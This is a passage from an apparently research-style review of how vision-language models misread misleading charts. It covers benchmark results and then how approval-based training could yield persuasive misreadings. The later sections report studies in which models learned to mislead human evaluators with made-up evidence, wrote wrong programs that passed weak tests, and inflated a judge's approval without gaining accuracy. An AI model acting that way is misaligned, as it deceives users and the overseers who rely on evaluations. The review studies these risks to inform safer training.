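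A strict rule about axes would do little to prevent many of the misleading claims that people support with charts. Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, analysed 9,958 Twitter posts from 2020 and 2021 that contained charts about COVID-19. Only 12% of the posts had a chart that broke common design rules, and truncated axes were even rarer. Charts that broke these rules were about as common in posts whose text contained a reasoning error (11%) as in posts whose text did not (13%).

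The errors were mostly in what people concluded from accurate charts. One person posted a falling curve of deaths in Sweden, which had fewer restrictions than its neighbours, to argue that restrictions were unnecessary everywhere. The post left out nearby countries with fewer deaths. Another noted that vaccinations in Uruguay had begun shortly before a large rise in cases, and implied that the vaccinations had caused the rise. A third treated COVID-19 as a minor concern because it accounted for "only" one in 23 deaths on one day.

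Lisnic and colleagues probably understate the harm from distorted charts. They classed a post as misleading only if its text expressed an opinion and contained a reasoning error, so a neutral post with a badly truncated chart would not count, however many readers it misled. They chose this definition partly because people disagree about which charts are deceptive. When four of them rated 400 posts for deceptiveness, their agreement was far below the usual standard for this kind of research.

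Earlier surveys had different results partly because of how researchers chose the charts. In a collection of 1,143 charts that people had labelled as misleading, 57% had problems with design or perception and only 7% were accurate charts with a misleading message. People seem to call a chart misleading mainly when they can see something wrong with the drawing, so such collections will miss many accurate charts that support false claims.

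These findings are relevant to vision-language models because a model that describes a chart writes the same kind of text as those posts. It can read every point on the Uruguay curve correctly and still suggest that vaccination caused the rise in cases. Checking the values would miss this error, and redrawing the axis would not prevent it.

### Corrections that help readers

Corrections help to some extent when a chart is drawn misleadingly. In *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues (2022) showed 441 Americans charts of real health data, each with two bars whose values differed by 10 to 20%. Participants rated the difference on a slider from 0 ("very small") to 100 ("very big"), first for a mix of accurate and truncated charts and then for corrected versions of the truncated ones.

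Each participant saw either an accurate redrawing of the chart or the misleading chart with one of three additions: a visual cue to read it carefully, a written explanation, or a written warning about possible deception. Across all four corrections, the average rating fell by 12 points. The redrawn chart had the largest effect, which makes sense if the exaggeration comes from the picture itself. A week later, 400 participants rated the original misleading charts again. Their ratings were still about 6 points lower than at first, and it no longer mattered which correction they had seen.

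The corrections helped much less with charts participants had not seen before. Before any correction, people rated the difference in a truncated chart 32 points higher than other participants typically rated it in the accurate version. For new truncated charts, the exaggeration was still 28 points, both immediately after the corrections and a week later. The written explanation helped most with new charts at first, but that advantage disappeared within a week.

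A model that notices a truncated axis could therefore redraw the chart from zero, which would probably help the reader more at first than a written warning. Frequent warnings may also make readers more sceptical of charts in general, including accurate ones. After the corrections, participants rated the differences in accurate charts lower too. However, Wijnker and colleagues had no group that rated the charts without seeing corrections, so some of that decline may have come from rating one chart after another.

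## How models fare on misleading charts and literacy tests

Researchers have given vision-language models the same kinds of tests that show how people misread charts. The results are evidence about whether a model that reads ordinary charts well will also read misleading ones correctly.

### Near chance on misleading charts

In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models released in 2023 and 2024 on 143 questions about misleading charts. The questions came from CALVI, CHARTOM (a test that uses the paired charts Rho and colleagues showed to students) and a new set about 42 real charts. For comparison, the models also answered 124 questions about well-made charts.

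On average, the models got 26.4% of the questions about misleading charts right, while random guessing would have scored 25.6%. The same models averaged about 50% on the well-made charts and 80% on ChartQA. People find misleading charts harder too, but they did better than the models on both CALVI and CHARTOM.

Models can average near chance without guessing. Tonglet and colleagues had three mid-sized models reason step by step, and examined each model's responses to 30 misleading charts. The misleader caused 14 to 18 wrong answers per model, while faulty arithmetic caused only three or four. Each model also reached two right answers through wrong arithmetic, in some cases by rounding a wrong number to the nearest option.

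Tonglet and colleagues conclude that better ChartQA scores are unlikely to make models robust to misleading charts. Their most striking evidence is that the two best models on CALVI's misleading questions ranked second and third from the bottom on ChartQA. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the comparison rests on 45 questions. Also, a model that can't make out the shape of a chart can't be misled by it, so a weak model that guesses can score higher than one that reads charts better but relies on how the bars look.

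Over all 143 questions, some skill carries over from well-made charts to misleading ones. The 19 models' published scores on the two kinds of chart have a correlation of about 0.7, close to the 0.63 that Ge and colleagues found among people. But a model that scored 10 points higher on well-made charts typically scored only about three points higher on misleading ones.

ChartQA scores do little to distinguish the best models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 90.8%, and GPT-5, which Tonglet and colleagues added later, scored 89.6%. On the misleading charts, GPT-5 scored 55.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 39.9%. GPT-5 also led by 18 points on the well-made charts from the literacy tests, so the two models differed in ordinary chart reading in a way their ChartQA scores did not reflect.

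### Misleaders that fool models, people or both

The models did worst on charts that show values as areas, averaging 7.4%. People scored 91.5% on the equivalent charts in the study by Rho and colleagues. Models did better than people on charts with two different value axes, scoring 35.5% compared with 16.1%. Both had trouble with three-dimensional effects.

These comparisons rest on only five questions about areas and eight about double axes. Tonglet and colleagues accepted typed numbers only if they were within 5% of the true value, while Rho and colleagues used a much looser cut-off for comparisons between bars. Some of the gap on area charts may therefore come from stricter marking of the models.

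The models averaged 25.1% on charts with truncated axes and 28.1% on those with inverted axes, the two most common misleaders. The causes of these similar scores may differ. When Tonglet and colleagues asked one model, InternVL2.5-8B, to copy out the data behind each chart, it produced a correct table for 81% of the charts with truncated axes but only 15% of those with inverted axes. A model can often read the values on a truncated axis and still get the comparison wrong, much like the people who typed in the right values but judged the change to be more severe than it was. An inverted axis usually makes the model misread the values.

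A second experiment comes closer to measuring false impressions. It used four pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data once faithfully and once misleadingly. The models rated what they saw on a scale from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot"). There is no correct rating, but a model that rates the two versions differently has responded to how the data was drawn as well as to the data itself.

The average difference between the two versions was about as large for the models as for people in an earlier study. The difference was statistically significant for a truncated bar chart and a truncated line chart, but not for a bubble chart or a 3D pie chart. This fits Correll and colleagues' finding that truncation exaggerates changes in lines as much as in bars. But four pairs of charts are a small sample, and Tonglet and colleagues call the result preliminary.

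### Newer models and trap answers

*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, Misleading ChartQA, with 3,026 multiple-choice questions on 21 misleaders and 10 chart types. Experts wrote the first questions, and GPT-4o produced variations by changing the code, data and wording. Experts and 20 doctoral students in data visualization then checked the results. Each question includes a trap answer that matches the misleader, so the test can separate errors the misleader caused from other mistakes.

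InternVL2.5-78B, the best of the 16 models that Chen and colleagues tested, answered 48% of the questions correctly. Newer models do better. In *Navigating the Mirage*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present a system for resisting misleading charts, but they also tested models without it on 305 of those questions.

| Model | Correct | Trap answer | Other error | Traps as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
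| Random guessing | 25.4 | 25.4 | 49.2 | 34 |
| ChartMoE | 33.1 | 43.3 | 23.6 | 65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.6 | 40.0 | 14.4 | 73 |
| o4-mini | 55.1 | 34.4 | 10.5 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.2 | 21.0 | 11.8 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.5 | 19.3 | 10.2 | 66 |

All figures are percentages. The row for random guessing comes from Chen and colleagues, who used a different sample of the questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave less than half as many trap answers (the wrong answers a misleading chart suggests) as Qwen3-VL-8B, so the problem is shrinking. But trap answers still made up about two thirds of Gemini's errors, almost twice the share that random errors would produce.

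Small differences between models in this table mean little. Elsewhere, *Navigating the Mirage* reports that a standard Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.1% on the same questions, with 27.2% trap answers. The models' ranking also changes with the charts. On a separate collection of 110 deceptive charts, o4-mini scored 69.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.2%.

A model can read standard charts well and still do poorly on misleading ones. On a mixed test, ChartMoE, a model specialized in charts, correctly answered 108 of 122 questions about standard charts (88.5%) but only 39 of 122 about misleading ones (32.0%). The two halves use different charts and questions, so the 57-point gap partly reflects differences in question difficulty. But the gap is hard to explain without the misleaders, because trap answers were also ChartMoE's most common response on the larger test.

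Better chart reading can increase trap answers at first. In Chen and colleagues' results, the smallest InternVL2.5 model, with 1 billion parameters, chose the trap on only 14% of the questions but made other errors on 64%. It apparently could interpret too little of the charts or the instructions to be misled. The 4-billion-parameter version chose the trap on 40% and made other errors on 24%. The trap rate then fell slowly with size, to 32% for the largest model.

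Charts with unconventional scale directions, such as an inverted axis, misled the models most often. Averaged over the models, 67% of responses to these charts were trap answers, and only 9% were other errors. For charts with cherry-picked data, 52% of responses were trap answers. Cherry-picking is harder to detect from the image because the chart is drawn correctly and the model has to notice what is missing.

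### The same data drawn two ways

A misleading chart may also be hard to read for ordinary reasons, such as small print or an awkward question. To isolate the effect of the distortion, researchers need a faithful version of the same chart. *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) introduces VisDeception, a benchmark of 800 such pairs built with data from ChartQA, with 100 pairs for each of eight kinds of distortion. The questions give no hint that a chart may be misleading.

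Models answer on a seven-point scale, for instance from a strong decrease to a strong increase. A program computes the right answer from the data table, so it is the same for both versions. The deception score measures how much further from that answer the misleading chart moves the model:

deception score = (1/N) × Σ (|Mᵢ − Gᵢ| − |Oᵢ − Gᵢ|)

Here N is the number of pairs, Gᵢ is the right answer for a pair, Oᵢ is the model's answer for the original chart and Mᵢ is its answer for the misleading one. One pair compares the revenues of two football clubs, which differ by about 15%, so the right answer is option 3. If a model chooses 4 on the original chart and 6 on the truncated one, its error grows from one step to three, which adds two to the sum.

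| Distortion | Average of ten models | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.85 | 1.97 | 0.18 | 2.09 |
| Chart type unsuited to the data | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 1.58 |
| Symbol sizes out of proportion | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Truncated axis | 0.26 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.66 |
| Misleading map colours | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Stretched or squashed chart | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
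| Two value axes | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3D pie or ring chart | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

Inverted axes again did the most damage, though their score is so high partly because of the scale. A model that mistakes a moderate increase for a moderate decrease shifts its answer four steps, whereas one that exaggerates the gap between two bars may shift it only one or two. The table shows how far each distortion moved the answers, but a low score for truncation does not mean that few models were influenced by the taller bar.

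Overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest deception score, 0.10, and Qwen3-VL-8B the highest, 0.64. Larger Qwen models were not less easily deceived: the 32-billion-parameter version scored 0.62 and the 2-billion-parameter version only 0.25. But the small model's result is probably not a sign of skill. Its score was exactly zero for truncated axes and for double axes, where it apparently gave the same answer to both versions every time. A model that ignored the images would also have a deception score of zero. On twin charts, however, a model that always gives the same answer would have a pair accuracy of zero. Using both kinds of pair would show whether a model responds to changes in the data and ignores changes in the drawing.

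A model's results can also depend on the version of the test. In an earlier study by the same team, *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025), inverted axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models, and truncated axes affected seven, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the newer study, neither distortion had a significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team had expanded and varied the charts between the two studies, so the model's apparent robustness may not extend to every truncated or inverted chart.

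### Literacy scores and prior knowledge

The best models now outscore people on tests of ordinary chart reading. In *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave VLAT to 15 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 94.9%, compared with 65.5% for people in the original VLAT study. GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% when it answered directly and 93.9% when the prompt told it to explain its reading first. These scores may understate the models' abilities, because Lee and colleagues set each model to its lowest reasoning effort where they could.

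VLAT uses real data, so a model may know an answer without reading the chart. A variant called reVLAT keeps the chart types and tasks but randomizes the values. On reVLAT, accuracy on direct answers fell to 93.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 66.2% for GPT-5.5. The drop could come from misreading the charts, or from reading them correctly and then answering from memory anyway.

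Lee and colleagues designed a third test, the Counterfactual Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (CVLAT), to tell these apart. Its 48 questions use charts that contradict well-known facts. In one illustration, a bar chart shows South Korea with a larger population than China. One answer option matches the chart and another matches the real world.

Two further conditions measure what each model can do. In one, the same chart has neutral labels, so the model can read it but has no relevant facts to recall. In the other, the model gets the question with no chart. After a correction for guessing, Lee and colleagues compute for each question:

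VF = rate of answers that follow the chart / accuracy on the chart with neutral labels

FA = rate of answers that follow the facts / accuracy without a chart

reliance index = (VF − FA) / (VF + FA)

Suppose a model reads the neutral chart correctly 80% of the time and follows the original chart 60% of the time. Its VF is 0.75. If it knows the fact 80% of the time but gives it as the answer only 20% of the time, its FA is 0.25. The index is 0.5, on a scale from −1 (always the facts) to +1 (always the chart).

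| Model | Accuracy with neutral labels | Follows the chart | Follows the facts | Reliance index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 90.8 | 6.1 | +0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 79.4 | 13.7 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 49.0 | 38.3 | +0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.1 | 38.1 | 50.7 | −0.50 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.8 | 17.5 | 57.8 | −0.59 |

The first three columns of figures are percentages. Lee and colleagues also tested 30 people, and all of them relied more on the chart than on the facts. Of the 15 models, four clearly favoured the chart and five the facts. For the other six, including GPT-5.5, the results were too uncertain to tell which they favoured.

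Qwen3-VL-32B read most of the neutral charts correctly, but only 38% of its answers followed the chart when the labels were familiar. Its errors therefore came largely from overriding charts it could read. Larger models did not always follow the chart more often. The smallest of the three Qwen3-VL models followed the chart and the facts about equally often, while the two larger ones followed the facts more often, although all three had learned roughly 63% of the facts.

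Instructions changed these tendencies unpredictably. Telling GPT-5.5 to treat the chart as the truth had no detectable effect. Telling Qwen3-VL-32B to put its own knowledge first made it follow the chart more often, raising its index from −0.50 to +0.26. Its typical response also grew from 7 tokens to 212 and often began by describing the chart. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing this description made the model use values it had skipped when answering briefly.

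Prior knowledge can help a model answer correctly despite a misleading chart. Tonglet and colleagues found that models did better on real misleading charts (34.7%) than on CALVI or CHARTOM, which use made-up data. They picked 22 of the real-world questions that someone could answer from general knowledge, and GPT-4o got 77% right with the charts and 50% without them. Prior knowledge would not help with a chart of last week's figures, and it can make a model seem better at spotting distortion than it is.

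Following the chart in CVLAT also doesn't mean a model will be fooled by misleading charts. A good reader needs to trust the values in CVLAT's charts, which plot false data accurately, but distrust the shape of a misleading chart, which presents true data deceptively. A single score for how often a model follows the chart cannot measure both skills.

### Reading charts and spotting what is wrong with them

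A high literacy score does not guarantee that a model can say what makes a chart misleading. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, tested three models on a version of VLAT with new charts and questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.7%, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%. Claude's score is too low because the model often discussed every option, which led the marking program to count some correct responses as wrong. Models with high averages also failed consistently on some tasks. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro never found the extreme value in a stacked area chart in 120 attempts.

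Seto and colleagues then gave the models a list of misleaders with definitions and asked which ones appeared in each of 2,855 charts from Misleading ChartQA. They scored the overlap between the model's list and the correct one, so naming the right misleader along with two wrong ones scored one third. All three models did poorly overall, but Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest literacy score, did best.

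The models also flagged problems in charts from which the researchers had removed the misleader. Across 285 such charts, Claude named 250 misleaders, GPT-5.2 Pro named 418, and Gemini 3 Flash named 625, which is more than two per chart. Some of these may be real flaws, since removing one flaw does not make a chart perfect. The most commonly reported flaw, that the chart was too small, is also partly a matter of judgement. Still, a model that flags nearly every chart does little to help users find the ones that deserve suspicion.

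### The missing before-and-after comparison

The newest models tested in these studies are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the studies tests the current leaders, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the results do not show how the strongest models handle misleading charts.

More importantly, a search found no study that tests a model on the same misleading charts before and after training that rewards chart answers. ChartMoE's poor result does not show the effect of such training, because *Navigating the Mirage* does not report how the model performed before it specialized in charts. The training in that paper does not show this effect either, because it uses misleading charts and penalizes trap answers.

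Better results on unfamiliar charts are only indirect evidence of how models handle misleading ones, because an unfamiliar chart can still be honest. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* reports that its training, which rewards more than the answer, brought the largest gains on charts unlike those in the training data. The Chart-RL experiments by Zhang and colleagues are more relevant because they included changes of scale and logarithmic axes, but the results on those charts were inconclusive.

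The models that Chen and colleagues tested included Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the starting model in all three chart recipes. It gave 34.2% correct answers, 30.7% trap answers and 35.1% other wrong answers. To complete the missing experiment, researchers could put the same questions to the versions trained on chart answers.

They would need to report trap answers separately, because accuracy could rise while the model became easier to mislead. If training turned 10 percentage points of other errors into correct answers and 5 into trap answers, accuracy would reach 44%, but trap answers would rise to 36%. The 7-billion-parameter version of the same model likewise gave more correct answers (37.7%) and more trap answers (34.9%) than the smaller one.

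## When training could reward a persuasive misreading

A model misled by a chart usually explains its wrong answer, and a reader may believe the explanation. Training could make such explanations more convincing, but only if it rewards convincing errors more than unconvincing ones.

If a model answers that the new tax rate is more than five times the old one, a program that compares only final answers gives it the same reward whether it offers a careful-sounding measurement or nonsense as support. The program doesn't catch invented readings, but it doesn't favor persuasive ones either. A person or a language model that reads the whole response may approve the careful-sounding version more often. Training on that approval could produce persuasive misreadings, which are wrong answers about a chart with explanations convincing enough for readers to accept.

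Some chart rewards mix the two approaches. The judge that Bai, Dhanda and Jain used scores the reasoning but gives 0 to every wrong answer, so a plausible rationale raises the score only when the answer is right. That could encourage a model to invent convincing readings to support right answers, but not to produce persuasive misreadings that lead to wrong ones.

### Training for human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on training for approval, which used written passages and computer programs instead of charts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model to predict people's ratings, then training a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

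In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two responses. In the programming task, a program earned reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

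Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and correct judgements earned them more money.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
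|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The first column of figures is in percentage points, and the others are percentages. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

Evaluators approved more of the model's answers after training, although correctness barely improved. In the first row, they misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing. They were still making an effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training.

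The model made up evidence before training too, but evaluators often found it irrelevant, and some arguments switched sides halfway through. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the made-up evidence supported them better. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an answer that only looks sourced can be told from one that is sourced only if someone checks. Similarly, someone would have to check the chart to discover that a measurement relies on gridlines that aren't there.

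The programming result is also a warning about automatic rewards. No judge read those programs during training, but the model still learned to write wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read. Training on a fixed rule can therefore produce persuasive errors if the rule accepts errors that people also miss. For example, the 5% margin for chart answers can accept readings that reverse the order of two similar bars, and a reader who glances at the chart may not notice the reversal.

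In an appendix, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, which is the closest of their experiments to training on chart answers. Correctness rose, but on a subset of 160 questions, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' rate of accepting wrong outputs increased much less than with the original rewards. The explanations on the reading task were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "unsure", because the reward did nothing to improve them. This is good evidence that rewarding right answers does not, by itself, teach a model to persuade.

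### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems with the reading experiment. The reward model never received the passage, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded. The model being trained received a truncated passage that, in about 86 to 88% of cases, did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, but it could still learn to argue well for a guess.

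Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, using a newer model that could take longer inputs, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward increased.

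They did not repeat the human evaluation, so the corrected model's remaining errors may still have become more convincing. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, where the same kind of shortening cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

That defence has some merit, but the paper presented its set-up as standard practice, and few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it cannot answer. The results are better evidence of what can happen under poor supervision than of what RLHF usually does. The same conditions would still arise in chart training if the images were too small for the model to read and its judge had neither the image nor a stored answer.

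### When the judge is a model

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because human ratings are expensive. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then favoured the answers the model had approved. The share of its own answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

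Zhou also ran the training with exact matches to the correct answers in place of the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between approval and accuracy did not grow. The training method and the data were the same, so the judge caused the inflation.

How large that gap can get depends on how often the model is wrong:

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × wrong answers accepted − accuracy × right answers rejected

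The last two quantities are rates between 0 and 1, so the gap can be no larger than 1 − accuracy, which it reaches when the judge accepts every answer. The small BigCharts-R1 model answers 88.2% of ChartQA questions correctly, so a judge could overstate its accuracy by at most 12 points. On the reasoning questions in CharXiv, where the model scores 37.4%, the gap could reach 63 points. Training on a judge's approval is therefore riskiest on hard charts, where readers most need help.

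Zhou's policy worked in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. With normal reasoning, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The effect also varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, approval became inflated in three of five runs.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models judge chart answers, without training any model on charts. The 14 vision-language models saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation supporting that answer. The chart questions came from ChartQA and ChartQAPro. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 44% of the wrong chart answers and 25% of the right ones. With an ordinary explanation, they rejected 36% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones.

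The explanations made the judges more lenient towards both right and wrong answers, without clearly making them worse at telling the two apart. A model in training would still gain by writing plausible explanations, whether or not it had read the chart correctly. It would not need rhetorical tricks, since 41 deliberate persuasion techniques worked no better on average than a plain justification across charts, medical images and other pictures. Generic text that did not support the particular answer did not help. Some judges were not persuaded, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they came with explanations.

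Training can also magnify a judge's weaknesses. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how a tendency in a judge can become a rule in the model that learns from it.

A judge that first commits to its own answer is harder to fool. In Zhou's experiment, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to about 1%. Cai and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from a similar instruction, perhaps because their judges could answer only about half of the questions themselves, while Zhou's judge could solve more than 90% of its problems. Misleading charts would be hard for this method because the judge can fall for the same trap as the model it is judging. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the trap answer on 40% of the Misleading ChartQA questions in *Navigating the Mirage*, so as a judge it would often reach the same wrong answer and approve it.

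### Confidence when a value can only be estimated

A response can also persuade by sounding certain. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO can make models overconfident about uncertain outcomes. Their models stated the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one.

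In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability, GRPO pushed the model to the most extreme answers available, 1% and 99%. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell trait. Its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 29 percentage points on average. When they stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, the difference fell to about 4 points. Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the problem.

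To see why the division matters, suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half the responses in each group give 70% while the other half give 90%.

| Outcome | Reward for saying 70% | Reward for saying 90% |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| It does not happen | −1.20 | −2.30 |

Compared with saying 70%, saying 90% earns slightly more reward when the event happens and much less when it does not. The average reward is −0.61 for saying 70% and −0.77 for saying 90%, so the accurate answer earns more on average. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size between the small gains and the large losses, so the better half of each group always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse half −1. Saying 90% is better in the 70% of cases where the event happens, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training favours it.

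This finding does not carry over directly to the chart recipes. An unlabelled bar may be hard to read, but it has one true value, so the stored answer is the same every time. When the stored answer is fixed, dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages but not which responses do better. The model also does not have to give a probability in these recipes.

The bias could appear if developers rewarded a model in this way for stating, for instance, the probability that an unlabelled bar is above 47. Many bars slightly above 47 would look the same to the model as bars slightly below it, so the outcome would be uncertain from its point of view. Bereket and Leskovec did not test charts, so this is an inference from their results.

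Ordinary answer matching encourages unwarranted certainty in a simpler way. If the final answer is 37, the reward is the same whether the rationale calls it exact or a rough estimate, so training doesn't encourage the model to disclose that it guessed. It does encourage guessing, because a guess may fall within 5% of the true value and be rewarded, while a response that says the bar can't be read precisely and gives no number earns nothing.

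### Predicting what readers will conclude

*CHARTOM* (Bharti, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can predict which charts will mislead people. Each of its 112 charts comes with a FACT question about the data and a MIND question about human readers. One bar chart shows 250 dogs adopted in 2018 and 300 in 2019, on an axis that starts at 240. The FACT question is how much food the 2019 dogs will eat in their lifetimes if the 2018 dogs will eat 1 million bags. The answer is 1.2 million, but someone who compares the heights of the bars will say 6 million. The MIND question is what fraction of university students the chart will mislead when they answer the FACT question.

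The answer to the MIND question is the share of 68 students who got the FACT question wrong. Bharti and colleagues call this share the Human Misleadingness Index. Truncating the value axis of bar charts raised the average index from 0.31 to 0.53.

The index is an imperfect measure of how misleading a chart is, because it counts every wrong answer, whatever the cause. For one group of bar charts, it was 0.76 for the undistorted versions and 0.69 after the researchers compressed the value axis. About three quarters of the students therefore got the undistorted versions wrong. Many of them had probably estimated badly, since CHARTOM accepts typed numbers only within 10% of the truth. The index also misses false impressions in people who read the values correctly, as people did in the truncation experiments.

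All ten models that Bharti and colleagues tested made more mistakes on the distorted charts. The best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did at least about as well as the students on FACT questions overall. Distortions that misled people more tended to mislead the models more (rank correlation 0.60).

The models were poor at predicting human errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, missing the index by 0.24 on average, and Llama 3.2 did worst, at 0.46. Based on the average index for each type of distortion, always answering 0.5 would miss by about 0.28, so only Gemini 2.5 Flash beat that strategy. The models generally underestimated the harm from the most misleading charts and overestimated it for harmless ones. These models are much less capable than current ones, so the result is weak evidence about what the best models can predict now.

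Bharti and colleagues want models to use this ability to warn people. A model that knows how readers will see the tax chart can tell them that the axis starts at 34 and that the rise is only 4.6 points. It could also use that knowledge to choose the drawing or wording that most exaggerates the rise. An answer reward favours neither use. A model can also learn to persuade without explicitly predicting how readers will respond. In Zhou's experiment, training favoured answers the judge had approved, which made the errors more convincing.

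### Conditions for persuasive misreadings

For chart training to make misreadings more persuasive to people, several things would have to happen together.

| Condition | Evidence from charts | Evidence from text or code |
|---|---|---|
| The model is often wrong | Observed, especially on misleading charts | Observed |
| Persuasive wrong answers can earn more reward than other wrong answers | Not in the answer-reward recipes | Observed |
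| Plausible explanations make a judge accept more wrong answers | Observed for most judges tested | Not needed where a weak rule replaced the judge |
| Training makes wrong answers more convincing to the judge | Not tested | Observed by Zhou |
| People also accept more of the wrong answers | Not tested | Observed by Wen and colleagues, under disputed conditions |

The second condition is the main difference between current chart training and the experiments on persuasion. Yao and colleagues used a model judge in chart training, but they also used a reward that depended on the answer. Developers would come closer to meeting the condition if they trained models to write chart descriptions or summaries, because these tasks often have no single stored answer and a judge's opinion is the easiest reward to obtain.

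Such training would be especially risky with misleading charts. The claim that the tax rate has multiplied by five matches the heights of the bars, so a judge misled by the truncated axis would approve it. A reader who glanced at the chart to check the claim would also see one bar more than five times as tall as the other.

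## Training rewards that check the reading as well as the answer

If developers have the data behind a chart, they can reward good chart reading by having a program compare the model's readings with that data, without relying on a judge's opinion. The methods Chart-RVR and ChartCynics add this kind of check to the answer reward. Faithful GRPO and PEARL do something similar for spatial and mathematical questions, and developers could adapt them to charts.

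### Rewards for the table and the steps

Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), in *Chart-RVR*, trained a small model to write the chart's type, the data table behind it, numbered steps and then the answer. Someone who finds a wrong answer can look for the mistake in the table or the steps. The team revised the paper in September 2026 under the title *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*.

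The total reward is a plain sum:

reward = format + length + answer + chart type + table + steps

The first four parts are each worth 1 or 0. A response passes on length if it has between 150 and 400 tokens, and a numeric answer passes if it is within the usual 5%. The table part compares the model's table with a reference table:

table = share of column headers found + share of cells correct + 0.5 for a valid table

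Suppose the reference table for the tax chart has the headers "Year" and "Top rate" and the rows (2012, 35) and (2013, 39.6). A model that writes 38 instead of 39.6 has both headers and three of the four cells right, so it earns 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.25. It would earn the same for writing 39.5, because a cell has to match exactly. Exact matching is reasonable when the chart prints its values, but it gives no credit for a close estimate on a chart with unlabelled bars.

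For the steps, a small language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a program measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction as those of a reference rationale:

similarity = (1 + cosine of the angle between the vectors) / 2

steps = average similarity of the first three steps + similarity of everything after them

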